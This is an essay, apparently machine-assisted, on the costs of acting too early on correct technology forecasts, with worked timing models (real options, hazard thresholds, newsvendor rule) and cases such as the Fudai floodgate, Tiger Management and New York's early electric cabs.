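# The costs of acting too early on correct technology forecasts, and what they imply for AI safety spending and regulation

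## Being right about a technology and wrong about its date

People who foresee a technology correctly often lose money or influence by acting years too soon. They found a company, fill a warehouse or pass a law before the conditions it needs exist. Such a commitment is a *premature action* if the forecast later proves right in substance. The resulting loss is one kind of *timing cost*, the extra loss from acting at the chosen date instead of the best date, whether too early or too late. Investors have argued about this problem for decades, and officials who build flood defences or store vaccines face it too. It now arises in artificial intelligence, where funders have to decide when to pay for safety research and legislators when rules should take effect.

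The MIT Media Lab of the 1980s is one example. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, liked to say that all communications media were "poised for redefinition", as Stewart Brand reports in *The Media Lab*, which he wrote after a visit. An extract on Medium Archive (2018) describes a computer that accompanied a violinist through changes of tempo, and two computers that arranged an appointment by telephone while their owners were out. Three decades later, in *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen compared the book with what had happened since and found the lab's expectations remarkably accurate. Much of what it described became ordinary in the 1990s and 2000s, from broadband to the pocket computer. He also noticed that few future millionaires appear in the book. Many times, somebody had been right about a product but a few years off, and a person the book never mentions made the money.

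A technology forecast has three parts that are easy to confuse: what will exist, when it will exist (the *arrival date*), and when acting on it becomes worthwhile. In 1998, after an early Apple digital camera had failed, the designer Don Norman predicted that digital cameras would dominate photography, but this took about ten more years. He had also advised the company that made the first digital picture frame, at a time when flat screens were expensive and homes had no wireless internet. The frame was of little use without *complements*, other products it depended on, such as cheap screens and wireless connections, and the company failed. Norman's *Predicting too early is as bad as not predicting at all* calls such forecasts "worthless" in practice.

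That is harsh, but his own list also shows that a forecast can be right in substance and still too coarse to act on. He foresaw household displays for weather and traffic, and the information did arrive, but on smartphones, which he had not foreseen. A manufacturer who believed him and built wall displays would have lost money even if it had got the year exactly right.

Larger samples give some idea of how common this is. Japan's government asks experts every five years which technologies will appear over the next 30. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys, held between 1970 and 1991, had come at least partly true by the time of a later review. That figure depends heavily on what counts as partly true. About 20 years after each survey, only 28% of the topics in the first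 and 10% of those in the fifth had been fully realised, though with a 30-year horizon a topic still missing after 20 years is not necessarily late. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but the figure was about 80% in computers and communication, which was the field with the best record and the one in which the Media Lab was forecasting.

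### Bottlenecks, and bets that cannot be small

Branwen argues that a technology's date is much harder to predict than its substance because a product becomes practical only when its worst component is good and cheap enough, and progress on that component usually depends on another industry. His best example is virtual reality, which engineers could imagine in the 1950s as a simple extension of the computer monitor. Jaron Lanier, who spent years trying to sell it, blames the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No virtual-reality project could have fixed that, whatever its budget, because the parts became cheap only after manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. The date of virtual reality therefore depended on smartphone sales, which were no easier to predict. An analyst whom Branwen quotes expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed year after year.

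Asking specialists about timing helps little. Researchers who live on grants have no reason to advise a 20-year pause, even if they all know about the bottleneck. Branwen argues that waiting for proof doesn't help either, because a good idea attracts so many optimists that one of them will already be trying when the obstacle disappears. His own evidence doesn't fully support this. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built his device for about $500 by mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, the headset was feasible for years without the optimists Branwen would expect to be working on it.

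The other half of the argument is that founders can't adjust the size of their bet, as investors can by buying more or fewer shares. Outsiders who are sure of a technology often have nothing suitable to buy, because the eventual winner may be private or may not exist yet. Even someone certain in 1909 that everyone would drive would have had to choose among 272 car companies, by Branwen's count. Three of them came to lead the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

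A large funder is better placed because it can back several attempts. Branwen suggests that venture funds keep a list of good ideas that failed and retry each one at growing intervals, say after 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years. An early prototype may also show which component is delaying the technology. That gives it *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An attempt that is bound to fail can therefore ruin its founder and still be worth funding for society. Branwen's evidence is anecdotal and mostly about computing, and he has no count of people who waited and did well, but his point about indivisible bets does not depend on one.

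### What early and late action cost

The losses from acting early take several forms:

- Capital sits idle until the arrival date and earns nothing.
- Goods decay and staff drift away, and replacing them adds to the *carrying cost*, the yearly cost of keeping something ready.
- Better designs make the early purchase obsolete, as when a camera on the headset replaced the external magnetic or optical equipment that early virtual reality needed to track a user's head.
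- Money and people tied up in one project are not available for another that would have paid sooner.
- The forecaster loses credibility.

Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, ran into the last of these. In December 1996, with the Dow Jones index at 6,437, he asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The index later rose to 11,497. In *Irrational Exuberance*, the investor Howard Marks (2000) guesses that Greenspan then stayed silent for two years because people complained that he was a wet blanket.

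Lateness has its own bill. A rival has taken the market, the price has gone up, or the harm has already happened.

Which error is worse depends partly on *lead time*, the time between deciding to act and having the result ready for use. Anyone who wants the shade of a tree in 15 years has to plant it now. It also depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If a house has a constant 2% yearly chance of a burst pipe, the chance in the eleventh year is still 2% after ten years without one. Finally, it depends on what is *irreversible*, meaning a cost that nobody can recover, such as a non-refundable deposit, or a harm that nobody can undo, such as a death.

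In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, told a conference in Toronto that "we should stop training radiologists now", because machines would obviously take over the work, perhaps within ten years. Ten years later the United States had roughly 10% more radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic had 55% more, according to a column on QOSHE, *Leaders Need to Stop Pretending They Can Predict the Future* (2026). Software may still take over the whole job, but a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would have run short of radiologists in the meantime, and it could not have fixed the shortage quickly because radiologists take years to train.

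### Is being early the same as being wrong?

A Wall Street saying holds that being early is the same as being wrong. Barry Popik's entry *Being late is the same thing as being wrong* records this version in print in 2003 and one about being late in 2004. The saying is older in speech. Howard Marks told an audience that he learned in the early 1970s that being too far ahead of your time is "indistinguishable from being wrong" (CFA Institute, *Howard Marks, CFA*, 2019).

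The standard example is Julian Robertson's hedge fund company, Tiger Management. When Robertson closed its funds on March 30, 2000, he described the boom in internet and technology shares in a letter as a pyramid "destined for collapse", but admitted that he had no advantage in predicting when (Tiger Management, 2000). His clients had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998. Marks dates the end of the market's record rise to March 10, so Robertson closed the funds 20 days after the turn he had been waiting for. Tiger is not a perfect example, because a losing bet on the Japanese yen in 1998 had also sent investors fleeing (Fortune, 2022).

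Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had worked out the mechanism three years earlier in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Their model has a manager who knows an asset's true value and clients who see only the manager's results. The price is sure to equal the true value at the last of three dates, but it may fall further before then. If the manager's investments return a fraction *x* of the starting money, the fund is left with *ax* + 1 − *a* of it, where *a* measures how strongly clients react to results. When *a* is 1, the fund shrinks only by its losses. When *a* is above 1, clients also withdraw money after a loss.

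In an invented example, a manager invests a $100 fund in an asset that trades at $80 and will certainly be worth $100. The price first drops 20% to $64, which leaves the fund at $80. If the clients leave their money in, the fund ends at $125. If *a* is 2, they withdraw $20, the manager has to sell at the bottom to pay them, and the fund ends at $93.75, smaller than it started despite a perfect forecast. The clients aren't being stupid, because from outside they cannot tell a competent manager with bad luck from an incompetent one.

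So early investors fail because other people can withdraw the money before the arrival date. Where they cannot, the saying no longer applies. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, kept his position by using a clause that let him lock up the investments concerned, according to LitCharts' guide to *The Big Short*. Shleifer and Vishny make the same point about a trader with enough capital, who can simply wait for the profit. Other funds made their money from timing, without betting against the bubble. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds, apparently well aware of the bubble, held technology shares heavily as prices rose and cut their holdings in particular shares before those fell.

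A public body that must be ready on an unknown day is in a different position, as the fishing village of Fudai in northern Japan shows. Tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 killed 439 people there. Kotaku Wamura, a mayor who had seen the 1933 tsunami, insisted on a floodgate 15.5 metres high. The original plan had been for the usual 10 metres or so, according to Iwate Prefecture's *Combining hard and soft countermeasures*, and critics called the higher gate wasteful. Construction lasted from 1972 to 1984 and cost 3.56 billion yen. The gate then stood for 27 years before the kind of tsunami it was built for came, on March 11, 2011. The sea rose as high as 20 metres and some water came over the top, but the village behind the gate was almost untouched, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* (2011).

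Wamura's gate stood idle for its first 27 years, but that doesn't mean he built it too early. Two great waves in the 115 years after 1896 suggest a chance of a little under 2% a year, though the data are very thin. At that rate, a new gate has about a 60% chance of going unused for its first 27 years, so the long quiet was the most likely outcome. There was also nearly a 20% chance of a wave during the 12 years of building. Because a gate takes that long to build, a village that waits for clear signs of the next tsunami will face it without a gate.

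Wamura also had more secure funding than Robertson, because the prefecture and the central government paid for the gate and nobody could withdraw the money once it was built. The gate didn't depend on a complement that did not yet exist, and it would not expire before it was needed. Preparations that lack these features can be premature even when the date is unknown.

### Which cases people remember

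Hindsight distorts both kinds of story. Early failures come to look foolish, and people invent reasons why they had to fail. The videophone flopped in the 1960s because the early machines weren't good enough, but the accepted explanation was that nobody wanted to put on make-up before taking a call. In 2012 Branwen watched his aunt video-chat on her phone with a daughter half a continent away.

By contrast, hardly anyone notices preparations that come in time. A school coach who grew up in Fudai told the Inquirer that he had never thought much about the floodgate before the tsunami. Wamura died in 1997, and residents began visiting his grave to pay their respects after the tsunami. If the tsunami had come in 2060 instead, the gate might still be known, if at all, as a mayor's wasteful project.

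Fudai is famous partly because it was an exception. According to *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change*, every other man-made tsunami defence in the region failed in 2011. The town of Taro had also prepared in good time, with a double wall about 10 metres high, but the sea overwhelmed it. Anyone who estimates the value of early preparation from Fudai alone will put it far too high. The forecaster John Vanston points out that the best forecasts often never come true, because somebody acts on them and prevents the event. A tally of predictions counts those forecasts as errors, and so understates the value of early preparation.

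People can tell only in hindsight that a forecast was right but early. While they were still waiting, forecasters who were early had the same evidence as those who were wrong, such as a product that did not sell or a danger that had not come. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans had made over those 50 years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. A fair judgement of an early commitment has to consider what its makers could have known when they made it, and compare it with similar commitments whose forecasts never came true.

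## How to calculate when to act

A commitment is premature if it comes before the best date to act, and that date has to be calculated from what people could have known beforehand. Four short calculations give the best date for a project whose costs and benefits follow known trends, a project of uncertain value, a disaster that may happen in any year, and a technology whose arrival date is unknown. Each compares the savings from waiting another year with the losses.

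### Projects with known trends

Suppose a project lasts for ever once someone builds it, and brings a benefit of *b* in the current year. Building it costs *K*, an amount that falls at a yearly rate *g*, and the interest rate is *r*. A builder who waits one more year saves *rK* in interest and *gK* because the price drops, but loses a year's benefit. Waiting pays as long as the saving is larger, so the best date is the one on which

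*b* = (*r* + *g*)*K*

Suppose a project costs 100 to build today, and that cost falls by 10% a year. The interest rate is 5%, and the project's benefit starts at 5 a year and rises by 1 every year, whether or not it has been built. Delaying the project by a year now saves 15 (10 from the lower building cost and 5 in interest) and gives up 5 in benefits. After about four and a half years, the building cost is down to 64, and the saving from another year's delay and the benefit given up are both about 9.5. Discounted to today, building then is worth about 420 after costs, compared with 400 for building now.

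The usual test of an investment, whether its total benefits exceed its total costs, only compares building today with never building. This project passes today, with benefits of 500 against a cost of 100, but someone who builds today because it passes incurs a timing cost of 20.

The exact date matters little in this example. Building in year 2 or year 7 instead of the best year loses only a little over 1% of the value, and waiting is worse than building today only if the wait is longer than ten years. Being early gets expensive when a complement is missing. If the same project earned nothing until year 10, because the screens or wireless connections it needed did not yet exist, building it today would waste about 78 of the 100 spent, since 22 put in the bank today would grow to enough to build it in year 10.

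The rule fails if the trends depend on the decision. Many technologies get cheaper because people buy them, so if every buyer waits for a lower price, the price doesn't fall. The benefit may also grow only after somebody has built the technology and customers have learned to use it.

Starships are the purest case of the problem. If spacecraft keep getting faster, a crew that leaves now may arrive to find that a later ship has overtaken it, which is the plot of A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944). Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, because each generation has a reason to leave the voyage to the next. His "wait calculation" shows that the reason does not last for ever. If the trip takes *τ* years with today's technology and speeds double every *h* years, a crew that waits *t* years arrives after a total of

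*t* + *τ* ÷ 2^(*t*/*h*)

Each year of waiting delays departure by a year but shortens the trip by less than the previous year did. The crew should leave when the trip takes *h*/0.693 years, because the two effects are then equal.

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) considers a trip that would take 100 years today, with speeds doubling every 15 years. Travelers would arrive soonest, in about 55 years, by waiting 33 years to leave. Once the trip takes less than about 22 years, a ship that leaves later will arrive later.

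The weakness of this calculation is that the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Kennedy and Heller used nearly the same formula, but their best departure dates differ by about 450 years. For a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star, Kennedy assumed growth of about 1.4% a year and found that the best departure was about 635 years away, with a trip of 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Heller measured growth in speed from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe and got 4.72% a year. Starting from Voyager's speed, that rate puts the best departure about 185 years from now.

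Kennedy also argued that nobody should delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough. In a passage quoted on the blog Centauri Dreams, he reasons that overall growth is the sum of many fields, so a discovery in one field is unlikely to change it suddenly. That may be right for ships with crews. But Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized sails with lasers, aims to reach a fifth of the speed of light from about 2040. Heller estimates that this would be about 150 years ahead of the historical trend.

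### Projects of uncertain value

Trends are rarely known this well. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an imaginary factory to show what uncertainty changes. The factory costs $800 to build, makes one widget a year forever, and can't be used for anything else. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, which are equally likely, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300.

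A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up can expect $386 in today's money, even though it gives up the first year's sales. That is $86 more than it can expect from building at once, and this difference is called the option value of waiting. Waiting is worth more because it avoids the $200 the firm would lose if it built at once and the price fell. If the firm could only build now or never, it should build now.

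Economists call such an opportunity a *real option* because it resembles a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing. In Pindyck's example, the true cost of building today is $800 plus the option's $386 value. The total of $1,186 is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

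In reality the uncertainty does not disappear after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how high a project's value *V* should be before a firm pays an irreversible cost *K*, if the value goes on fluctuating at random for ever. With a low threshold the firm gets a small profit soon. With a high one it gets a larger profit, but later and perhaps never. In their model, one dollar that the firm will receive when the value first reaches a threshold *X* is worth (*V*/*X*)ᵝ dollars today. The best threshold is therefore the one that makes (*X* − *K*)(*V*/*X*)ᵝ as large as possible, which is

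*X* = *K* × *β*/(*β* − 1)

The number *β* depends on the interest rate *r*, the payout *δ* and the volatility *σ*:

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

The payout is the finished project's yearly earnings as a share of its value, which a firm gives up while it waits. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value.

With an interest rate of 4%, a payout of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the formula simplifies to ½ + √(¼ + 2), so *β* is 2 and the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. For example, if a project costs $1 and is worth $1 today, a firm that invests now makes nothing. If the firm plans to wait until the project is worth $2, the opportunity is worth 25 cents today, compared with about 22 cents if it plans to wait for $1.50 or $3.

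At 30% volatility the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost, and at 10% it falls to about 1.4. A payout of 8% instead of 4% also lowers it to about 1.4, because a waiting firm then gives up more each year. With no volatility and a payout no higher than the interest rate, the firm should invest when the first year's payout equals *rK*, which is the rule for known trends with a constant building cost. Pindyck regards volatility of 20% or 30% as conservative for many projects. He thinks the theory helps explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for drilling rights while spending less on development. Oil had become cheaper, but its future price had also become harder to predict, which makes an unused right more valuable.

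The threshold is only right for a firm that can wait without losing the market to a rival, and most firms that develop a new technology have rivals. The working-paper version of the article, McDonald and Siegel (1982), covers a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for instance because another inventor brings out something better. A yearly chance of such a drop affects the threshold as if it were added to the interest rate. In the example above, a 5% chance that a rival makes the project worthless lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to about 1.6, and a 20% chance lowers it to about 1.3. This calculation treats the rival's arrival as a random event, unaffected by what the firm does. Real competitors watch each other, and a firm that knows the others are waiting has a reason to move first.

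### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

Waiting has option value only if the firm learns something in the meantime. In Pindyck's example, the firm learns next year's price whether or not it has built anything. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". It is a strong assumption, because if the only way to find out whether a technology works is to use it, a firm learns nothing by waiting a year.

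A small pilot is often best in that situation. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a company considering AI: introduce a full system now, run a pilot, or wait a year and then decide. The yearly gain from a system is the level of the technology multiplied by the company's ability to use it. The technology improves whatever the company does, but the company's ability improves only through practice.

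In the paper's main example, a full system costs 2 and the company's ability is 0.8. The technology stands at 1 and is likely to reach about 1.8 next year. A system installed now captures only a fifth of that improvement. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's ability to 1.2. Next year, a full system will be worthwhile for a company that only waited if the technology has reached at least 2.5, but a company that ran a pilot needs it to reach only 1.67. The net value is 0.117 for running the pilot, 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for installing a full system now. The pilot would still be better than waiting if it cost almost twice as much.

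The ranking depends on how easily the company can upgrade. If a system installed now could capture four fifths of later progress, it would be worth 0.358 and would beat both alternatives. With the same figures, it breaks even if it captures a little under half of that progress. The paper finds that below this point, good news about next year's technology can be a reason to postpone a full system. Greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and of the pilot, because the company can still decide against a full system later, but it doesn't change the average value of installing one now.

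In the model, the pilot is the best option because the company knows in advance how much it will learn. The paper has no data on real pilots, its figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. Still, the model's condition for a worthwhile pilot is useful in practice. What the company learns has to remain useful after the technology changes, so an impressive demonstration has no value if nobody learns from it. Tewari also recommends that a company decide beforehand which results would lead it to adopt the technology fully and which would lead it to abandon it. Otherwise a pilot can go on for years without leading to a decision.

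### Harm that waiting makes permanent

So far the irreversible step has been the investment. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper that year, studied projects that destroy something, such as a forest. In an example from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, an owner can keep a forest or turn it into farmland. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and farming the land later is worth 140.

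At even odds, a promise to keep the forest for good is worth 190. Keeping it only for now has an expected value of 230, because the owner can still turn the land into a farm if the forest proves ordinary. Clearing it immediately therefore has to bring in more than 230, not just more than 190. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that this premium for delay is formally the same as the option value in the factory example.

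In both cases waiting keeps the choice open, but for many dangers waiting closes it off. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applied the reasoning that favored waiting for the forest's owner to polluted lakes, where it favors acting because doing nothing may be the irreversible mistake. Once another species has replaced the trout, the trout may not return even after the water is clean. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can lift the controls, but if they wait and learn that it was, they have already lost the trout.

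An invented example shows how much it can matter whether spending can be stopped. Keeping a lake clean costs 2 a year, and there is a 5% chance that one more year of pollution will do permanent damage worth 400. In a year, scientists will know whether the lake is that fragile. At 5% interest, keeping it clean forever costs 42, while the expected damage is only 20, so a permanent commitment fails a simple cost-benefit test. But the authorities could pay for one year and stop if the scientists find no danger, which would cost 4 on average, a fifth of the expected damage. If keeping the lake clean instead required a treatment plant that cost 42 and had no resale value, the authorities would be right not to build it.

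*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects of irreversibility on when to act. A policy's sunk costs, such as filters that power stations have to install, are a reason to wait, while its "sunk benefits", the permanent damage it avoids, are a reason to act sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on the case. People who cite the real-options literature to argue for waiting, or the precautionary principle to argue for acting, have usually considered only one of the two.

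The best time to act also depends on what is uncertain. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) modelled a government that doesn't know whether pollution damage is growing or shrinking over the long run and must infer the trend from fluctuating yearly figures. Larger fluctuations make the government wait longer, as in McDonald and Siegel's model. But when the two possible trends are further apart, it acts earlier on average, perhaps partly because steep trends are easier to recognise.

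### Being ready for a danger

Flood defences and vaccine stores earn nothing until the day they are needed, so they require a different calculation. Suppose an event will happen once, in an unknown year, and its hazard rate *h* is rising. Without preparation it causes an additional loss of *L*. Preparation costs *K* to set up and has a carrying cost of *c* a year. Putting it off for a year saves *c* and also the interest on the set-up cost, *rK*. The price of the delay is a chance *h* of suffering the loss *L*, though in that case nobody has to pay *K* any more. So preparations should be ready as soon as

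*h*(*L* − *K*) > *c* + *rK*

For a loss of $10 billion, a set-up cost of $0.5 billion, a carrying cost of $0.1 billion a year and an interest rate of 4%, the right-hand side is $0.12 billion. Divided by 9.5, that gives a hazard rate of about 1.3% a year. A danger that will most likely not strike in the next 50 years can thus be worth preparing for now. (At a constant 1.3%, the chance of 50 quiet years is about 52%.)

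Work has to begin one lead time before the hazard rate reaches the threshold. If the rate is 0.5% today and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, it will pass the threshold in just under four years. If the preparations take six years, they should have started about two years ago, when the hazard rate was below 0.1% and the plan would have looked absurd. A *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that starts a measure when it is met, therefore has to be set well below the level at which the danger justifies the expense.

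Long lead times also change which forecasts matter. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (Aid, Federico and colleagues, 2014) studies power stations, which take from a year to build for a small wind farm to eight or ten years for a nuclear plant. It finds that when construction is long, a mistake about the long-term trend in demand does far more harm than a mistake about how much demand fluctuates. Someone who orders a ten-year project should therefore worry more about the long-term trend than about next year's surprises.

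If the hazard rate is constant, the formula doesn't depend on time, so if the preparation is ever worth buying, it is worth buying now. Fudai's floodgate is roughly such a case, with a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year. At the same 4% interest, and leaving upkeep aside, the gate was worth its 3.56 billion yen if it would prevent a loss of more than about 12 billion yen, regardless of the 27 years it sat idle.

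Quiet years matter when the hazard rate is unknown, as it is for new dangers. Suppose experts are evenly divided between 0.1% and 5% a year. The average is about 2.6%, above the threshold of 1.3%, so the preparations should go ahead. But each quiet year is evidence for the lower rate, and after about 30 of them the average has dropped to 1%. The expected saving then no longer covers even the carrying cost of $0.1 billion a year. Closing the store at that point may be sensible, even though the true rate may still be 5%.

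The even split was an assumption, and with odds of nine to one for the lower figure, the preparations would never have started. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, says that to his knowledge there are no easy formulas for such problems. Nobody knows at what temperature or what level of overfishing the damage suddenly becomes catastrophic, and a calculation that uses average values can leave out the catastrophe completely. He accepts that this is a reason to act early but cannot say how early.

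Even the interest rate to use over long periods is in dispute. A benefit of $100 in a hundred years is worth about $14 today at 2% and $2 at 4%.

Even though nobody knows the hazard rate, an official can use the formula to work out that the preparations are worth their cost if the rate is above 1.3%, then ask whether the true rate is likely to be higher. For some dangers the answer is obvious. Where serious estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the official has to rely on judgement, and presenting the decision as a spreadsheet calculation only obscures this.

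### An unknown arrival date

A flood comes once and is over. A new technology or a new market usually arrives and stays, so that every further year without preparation adds to the loss. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs *e*, each year of being ready too late costs *l*, and somebody has to choose the date in advance. Moving the date back by a year saves *e* if the technology has not arrived by then and costs *l* if it has. The best date is therefore the one by which the chance that the technology has already arrived equals

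*e*/(*e* + *l*)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

If being late costs nine times as much as being early, preparations should be ready at the 10th percentile of the possible arrival dates. Suppose the technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and each year of being early costs $10 million while each year of being late costs $90 million. The best date to be ready is then year 2, with an expected cost of $90 million. Aiming for year 10, the middle of the range, raises the expected cost to $250 million.

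A planner who follows the better rule will be early nine times out of ten, and in those cases the preparations will go unused for nine years on average. Each time, critics will be able to point out correctly that a later date would have been cheaper, but nobody could have known in advance which date to choose.

The rule can also favor waiting. A founder whose company would go bankrupt if it entered the market too early, but would lose only some market share if it entered too late, may find being early three times as costly as being late. That founder should aim for the 75th percentile of the forecast arrival date and let others enter first.

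Here, more uncertainty can be a reason to act sooner, whereas in McDonald and Siegel's model it is a reason to wait. If a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 5 and year 15, the 10th percentile is year 6. Widening the range to between now and year 20 keeps the same midpoint but moves the 10th percentile to year 2. A wider range makes a very early arrival more likely, and that is when being unprepared does the most harm. So not knowing when a technology will arrive is a reason to wait only if being late would do little harm.

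The losses from acting too early or too late are hard to estimate. If lateness is 4 times as bad as earliness, the date in this example is year 4, and if it is 19 times as bad, the date is year 1. The rule also assumes that each further year of lateness adds the same loss. When most of the harm happens at once, the calculation for a single event fits better. Few planners have to fix a date permanently. Those who can slow down or speed up should recalculate the percentile from the dates still possible whenever they learn something new.

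This rule is also easy to abuse, because a planner can excuse almost any waste by saying that good preparation looks premature nine times out of ten. Detecting the abuse takes a series of cases. If a planner prepares for 30 unrelated technologies and aims at the 10th percentile each time, about three of them should arrive before the preparations are ready. The chance that none does is only about 4%, so a planner who has never been late over that many cases is probably spending too early.

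## Early electric cars and the parts that were missing

Electric cars show how much money people can waste on a technology when something it depends on is missing. Entrepreneurs ran electric cabs in New York from 1897. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to have electric cars on sale by 1998. Around 2010, a company in Israel built a national network of battery-swapping stations.

All of them expected electric cars to become ordinary, and in California they now are. Zero-emission cars made up 29.1% of new-car purchases there in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025), though buyers were rushing to use a federal tax credit that ended on September 30. But the cab company collapsed, California withdrew its order before it took effect, and the Israeli company went bankrupt with about a thousand cars on the road.

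### Why a better product can take ten years to win

Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, explain such delays by separating how well a product performs in itself from how well it performs in use. An electric car's performance in itself depends on its battery and design. Buyers care about its performance in use, which also depends on where they can charge it. So when a new technology replaces an old one depends on how much work its complements, such as charging stations, still need. It also depends on how much the old technology can still improve, because each improvement raises the standard the new one has to beat.

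Adner and Kapoor tested this on the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. Ten new generations went on sale between 1972 and 2009, and each could print finer details than the machines it was meant to replace. Customers knew this and wanted finer details, yet some generations took over within a few years and others never did. To use a new machine, a chipmaker also needs a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and a resist, a coating that reacts to light. To judge how ready these complements were, they counted trade-journal articles about problems with them and checked the result with 32 industry experts. They also measured how much finer the old machines' printing became after the new ones went on sale.

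| Complements of the new technology | Room for the old one to improve | Cases | Time until the new one outsold the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | 4 | 3 years on average |
| Ready | Much | 1 | 7 years |
| Not ready | Much | 3 | More than 11 years on average |
| Not ready | Little | 2 | Never |

One of the slow generations, which printed with light of a shorter wavelength, took eleven years, mainly because chemists first had to invent a resist that worked with that light. In the meantime, a new kind of mask let the old machines print details of 350 nanometres instead of 500.

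The pattern is clear, but it rests on only ten cases spread across four categories. Adner and Kapoor had also predicted that where the old technology could hardly improve, the new one would take over suddenly after a long delay. This did not happen in either of the two cases of this kind, because a third technology that could use the existing masks and resists took over first. Adner and Kapoor also measured the old technology's room to improve by how much it did improve, which no forecaster can know in advance.

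Their method works better for ruling dates out. If hydrogen filling stations will take decades to build, an investor can rule out early adoption without knowing whether the hydrogen fuel cell will be ready in four years or eight. Chipmakers would have benefited from such a check. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the industry's official plans projected new machines reaching the mainstream in three to five years, but that they usually took twice as long, if they arrived at all.

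### New York's electric cabs

In 1900 petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the United States (Taalbi and Nielsen, *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, 2021). The historians David Kirsch and Gijs Mom warn that the usual production figures overstate the electric car's strength (*Visions of Transportation*, 2002). The 1899 figures combine private cars with about 850 electric cabs owned by one business. Among private cars, petrol was already ahead of electric.

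That business was the Electric Vehicle Company, which with its affiliates lasted from 1897 to 1912. It rented out cabs with drivers and did not expect customers to own a car. Its owners wanted to run an all-electric transport service of cabs and trams for whole cities. In July 1899 a trade journal reported orders for 4,200 vehicles, about five times as many as the fleets ever had.

The company ran its own charging stations, so it didn't need to wait for public ones. A manager from Chicago's electricity company said in 1899 that the cabs (most likely this company's) covered only about seven miles on each charge, because the staff changed the battery every time a cab came back. The company lacked a battery that lasted. Kirsch and Mom write that until the sturdier Exide battery came out in 1902, batteries wore out too fast for the business to stay profitable. They reach a similar conclusion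 about a sister venture in Paris, where even a battery that stored twice as much energy would not have been enough, because the main problem was how soon it wore out. London's electric cabs had a range of 30 miles, and only about 77 were ever built. The London company closed in August 1899 because of breakdowns and the cost of batteries and tyres, according to the Science Museum's *Bersey electric cab*.

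New York's electric taxi company had problems besides its batteries. National Geographic's *The forgotten history of New York's first electric taxi fleet* reports that the company's shares fell after a newspaper revealed in 1899 that it had obtained a loan by fraud. A fire later destroyed much of the fleet, and the company did not survive the financial panic of 1907. Petrol cabs struggled too. In Paris and Berlin they broke down so often that many new taxi firms failed, and one American trade journal claimed that takings per cab had halved once the novelty wore off. Motor-cab companies may have been poor investments in those years, whether their cabs ran on batteries or petrol.

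Adner and Kapoor's explanation only partly fits the cabs. A battery is part of the car, so by their definition it is a component, not a complement. Also, all ten of the chip-printing machines they studied were better than the old ones when they went on sale. The cab of 1899 was not clearly better than its rivals, even though its owners had already solved the problem of charging.

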